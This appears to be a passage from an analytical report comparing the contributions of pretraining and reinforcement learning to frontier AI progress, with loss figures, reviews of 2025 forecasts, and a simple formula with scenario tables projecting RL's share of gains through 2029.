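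Anthropic's more closely spaced models allow a better estimate. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and an unreleased model from November, loss fell by 0.012 and the index rose by 6.9 points. Even if the lower loss produced all 6.9 points, a fall of 0.002 would produce only about 1.2 at the same rate. The other 3.5 points of Fable 5.1's gain, about three-quarters of the total, would have come from post-training. This estimate is rough because small differences in loss are hard to measure precisely, and it covers only one pair of models.

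ChinaTalk makes the stronger claim that all progress between releases in one generation comes from post-training, and gives Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 as examples. The log-perplexity figures for the GPT pair are too far apart for this to be true, and Anthropic's Fable models also differ, with a loss of 0.248 for version 5.1 and 0.237 for 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic could have continued pretraining an existing model instead of starting a new one, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, but some of the gains would still come from pretraining. The claim fits the three Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 much better, since all three had a loss of 0.279.

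RL's share of post-training gains also varies between developers. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 got most of these gains from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers get more from fine-tuning because they rely more on imitating stronger models. If so, their own RL would account for less of their progress.

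### Anthropic's acceleration

Progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025. METR studied the company using its internal data and concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors), METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

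Nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, which is Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale RL. OpenAI had a similar acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, so the same change in training could explain Anthropic's.

Better pretraining probably contributed to the acceleration in capability, whether people or AI systems devised the improvements, so RL may not be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's figures, loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by 0.054 in the 21 months to the November 2026 internal model. That is about 1.7 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for capability. The explanations also lead to different expectations for 2027, because a late switch to RL can raise the pace once, while AI-assisted research could keep raising it.

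### How the 2025 forecasts fared

Ord argued in autumn 2025 that pretraining had stalled. This was nearly true of OpenAI's releases, apart from GPT-4.5, but a poor guide to 2026. GPT-5.2's log-perplexity was close to GPT-4's, but the figure fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

Other observers had expected pretraining to recover. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) attributed the slowdown to temporary causes. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas the old trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of that size needed at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. But OpenAI also needed those GPUs to serve users and run experiments, and RL offered a cheaper way to improve models in the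 meantime.

Epoch AI's researchers predicted that GPT-6 would take more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so the evidence supports only the direction of their forecast. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that larger runs weren't the main cause of the recovery there. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in methods. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

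Ord's other forecast, that developers would soon be unable to scale up RL with little extra compute, is harder to judge. The arithmetic is right for a developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 and 27 in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop from about 24 points a year to 17. Pretraining improved much more in the later period, so if the index measures both periods fairly, the yearly gain from everything else must have fallen by more than the total did. This modestly supports Ord's forecast, but the earlier period includes the one-off switch to reasoning, and Anthropic's models improved faster when OpenAI's slowed.

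Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that returns to reasoning training would stay high for at least another year, especially in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's continued progress up to GPT-5.2, with nearly unchanged pretraining loss, is consistent with this forecast. Capability scores alone can't test the forecast after GPT-5.2, because pretraining was also improving quickly. Epoch AI later added that much of the effort since o3 had gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and programming. Some of the continued gains may therefore have come from applying RL to new kinds of tasks, where returns were still high, rather than from doing more RL on the old ones.

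SemiAnalysis expected developers to spend more on RL than on pretraining. Cursor is the only company to have disclosed doing so, and its post-training figure includes more than RL.

### A formula for dividing the budget

A simple formula shows what the rival estimates imply for future shares. It is an illustration made for this comparison, and none of the forecasters has published it:

$$G = a\log_{10}P + b\log_{10}R$$

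$G$ is the capability a developer gets from compute. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute $P$ adds $a$ to $G$, and each tenfold increase in RL compute $R$ adds $b$. By Ord's exchange rate, a thousandfold increase in $R$ matches a tenfold increase in $P$, so $3b = a$ and $b = a/3$.

Suppose a developer has a total budget $C$ and spends a fraction $s$ of it on RL. Then $R = sC$ and $P = (1-s)C$. Capability is highest when moving a little compute from one kind of training to the other no longer helps:

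$$\frac{a}{1-s} = \frac{b}{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With Ord's exchange rate, the best share of the budget for RL is $(1/3)/(4/3)$, or 25%. If the developer keeps that split as the budget grows, $P$ and $R$ grow by the same factor, so RL also supplies 25% of the gain. If a tenfold increase in RL is worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, both figures are 50%. How fast the budget grows affects the size of the gain but not RL's share of it.

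By Ord's numbers, the ideal split puts 25% of compute into RL, but a developer that put in half would need only about 14% more total compute to reach the same performance. A share near half is therefore weak evidence about whether RL returns a third as much as pretraining or the same amount. A developer with 85% of its compute in RL would need about two and a half times as much compute as one at the ideal split. Cursor's 85% is more reasonable than this comparison suggests, because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining of Kimi K2.5.

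### The one-off gain from catching up

Before RL compute reaches parity with pretraining compute, RL's share of the gains can be far above 25%. Suppose pretraining compute stays fixed while RL compute rises from 1% to 100% of it. All of the gain then comes from RL. Total training compute rises from 1.01 to 2 times pretraining compute, which about doubles the developer's cost. The hundredfold increase in RL compute adds $2b$, which is $2a/3$ at Ord's exchange rate. Pretraining compute would have to grow by a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6, to add as much.

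The next hundredfold increase also adds $2a/3$, but it raises total compute about 50-fold, from 2 to 101. If the developer instead spent that budget in the ideal proportions, with 75% on pretraining, it would gain 3.5 times as much capability.

RL can therefore look dominant while its compute catches up with pretraining compute, even if Ord is right about its returns. Suppose a developer's RL compute is 10% of its pretraining compute at the end of 2026, and its total training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2025. If RL compute matches pretraining compute by the end of 2027, pretraining compute grows 2.2-fold that year and RL compute 22-fold. With $b = a/3$, RL supplies 57% of the gain from compute in 2027, then 25% in 2028 and 2029, when both grow at the same rate. With equal returns, RL supplies 80% in 2027 and 50% afterwards. Extrapolating from the 2027 model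 alone would overestimate RL's future contribution in both cases.

### Changing the assumptions

If total training compute grows fourfold a year, it will rise 64-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, which is less than the hundredfold step between GPT generations. You thought even one such step every three years, which requires nearly fivefold growth a year, would be ambitious. The table applies 64-fold growth to developers that already split their compute in the best proportions at the end of 2026. It shows the total gain in units of $a$, so a gain of 2 equals the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining alone.

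| Assumption for 2027–2029 | RL's share of the gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| RL returns twice as much as pretraining ($b = 2a$) | 67% | 5.4 |
| Equal returns ($b = a$) | 50% | 3.6 |
| Ord's exchange rate, but better methods double the RL slope ($b = 2a/3$) | 40% | 3.0 |
| Ord's exchange rate ($b = a/3$) | 25% | 2.4 |
| The same, and a stronger base model raises $b$ steadily to $a/2$ | 29% | 2.6 |
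| The same, but RL hits a ceiling after one more tenfold increase | 15% | 2.2 |
| The same, but pretraining returns half as much as before | 40% | 1.5 |

In the table, better RL methods and weaker pretraining both raise RL's share to 40%, but better RL methods increase the total gain, while weaker pretraining cuts it by more than a third. A developer that reported a growing RL share in 2028 could therefore be succeeding with RL or running out of ways to improve pretraining.

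The ceiling row assumes that the developer notices when extra RL stops helping and puts the rest of the new compute into pretraining. The developer's total gain then falls by only about 7%, because RL was supplying a minority of it. Developers can also add new tasks to raise the ceilings found in controlled runs, as Epoch AI thinks they have been doing, which makes this row a pessimistic case for RL.

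In the row with a stronger base model, the extra gain exists only because pretraining made each unit of RL more productive. The formula assigns this gain to RL, but Pachocki could fairly credit it to pretraining.

No published measurement supports $b > a$. The strongest evidence for RL comes from scores on particular kinds of tasks, and no one has compared a tenfold increase in RL with a tenfold increase in pretraining on a leading model. Anyone who expects RL to supply most gains after catch-up is therefore assuming that its returns are more than three times Ord's estimate, or that pretraining has become much less productive.

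Better methods could change the outcome more than compute does, and the formula can count them as extra compute. At Ord's exchange rate, RL methods would have to become about 4,000 times more efficient by 2029 for RL to supply half of the gain, even if pretraining methods did not improve. RL is a younger field, so faster progress is plausible, but a factor of 4,000 in three years would be extraordinary. Pretraining methods are also improving quickly, according to Kaplan. If they became ten times more efficient while RL methods did not improve, RL's share would fall from 25% to 18%, and the total gain would rise from 2.4 to 3.4.

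### What each view implies for 2027 to 2029

The table lists a different set of values for the formula to fit each of the three forecasts. The values were chosen for this report, because the forecasters have not given numbers in this form.

| View | Values | RL's share of the gain, 2027–2029 | Total gain | What would support it by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL will supply most gains | $b = 2a$ | About 67% | 5.4 | Large gains between models with equal pretraining loss, after RL has reached parity |
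| RL's cheap gains are nearly spent | $b = a/3$, with or without a ceiling | 15–25% | 2.2–2.4 | Small gains between such models, even after a tenfold increase in RL |
| Pretraining remains the source of new ability | $b = a/3$, with pretraining methods ten times more efficient | About 18% | 3.4 | Gains that follow falls in pretraining loss |

These gains can be roughly converted into points on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI valued early reasoning training at about a tenfold increase in pretraining, and o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o on the index, so $a$ might be about 15 points. The total gain of 2.4 at Ord's exchange rate would then bring about 12 points a year, and equal returns would bring about 18. OpenAI's models gained about 18 points a year between o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but that pace also included better methods, so it doesn't show that returns were equal. The value of $a$ is also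 very uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimates covered only three tests and ranged from no gain to a hundredfold one.

Hardware may limit pretraining at some companies because larger base models need more memory to serve. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 systems, announced for 2027, to come into use only in 2029. He thinks they would let companies such as OpenAI serve the next size of flagship model to all users, which Google and Anthropic could do in 2026–2027 with Google's own chips. If he is right, OpenAI would have a reason to spend more on RL in 2027 and 2028 than the best split in the table would allocate, even if the returns were poor.

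Limits on pretraining would push every developer toward RL. Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on log-perplexity, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to put very intensive RL on smaller, cheaper base models. Developers might even move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. If they had to keep pretraining compute at its late-2026 level while total compute still grew 64-fold, RL would supply all of the gain from compute in the formula. That gain would be a third as large as without the limit at Ord's exchange rate, but 58% as large with equal returns. Such a limit would slow progress much less if the optimists are right about RL.

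Short delays matter far less. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At fourfold growth a year, compute increases by about 17% in six weeks, which is roughly 4% of the projected gain from compute between 2027 and 2029.
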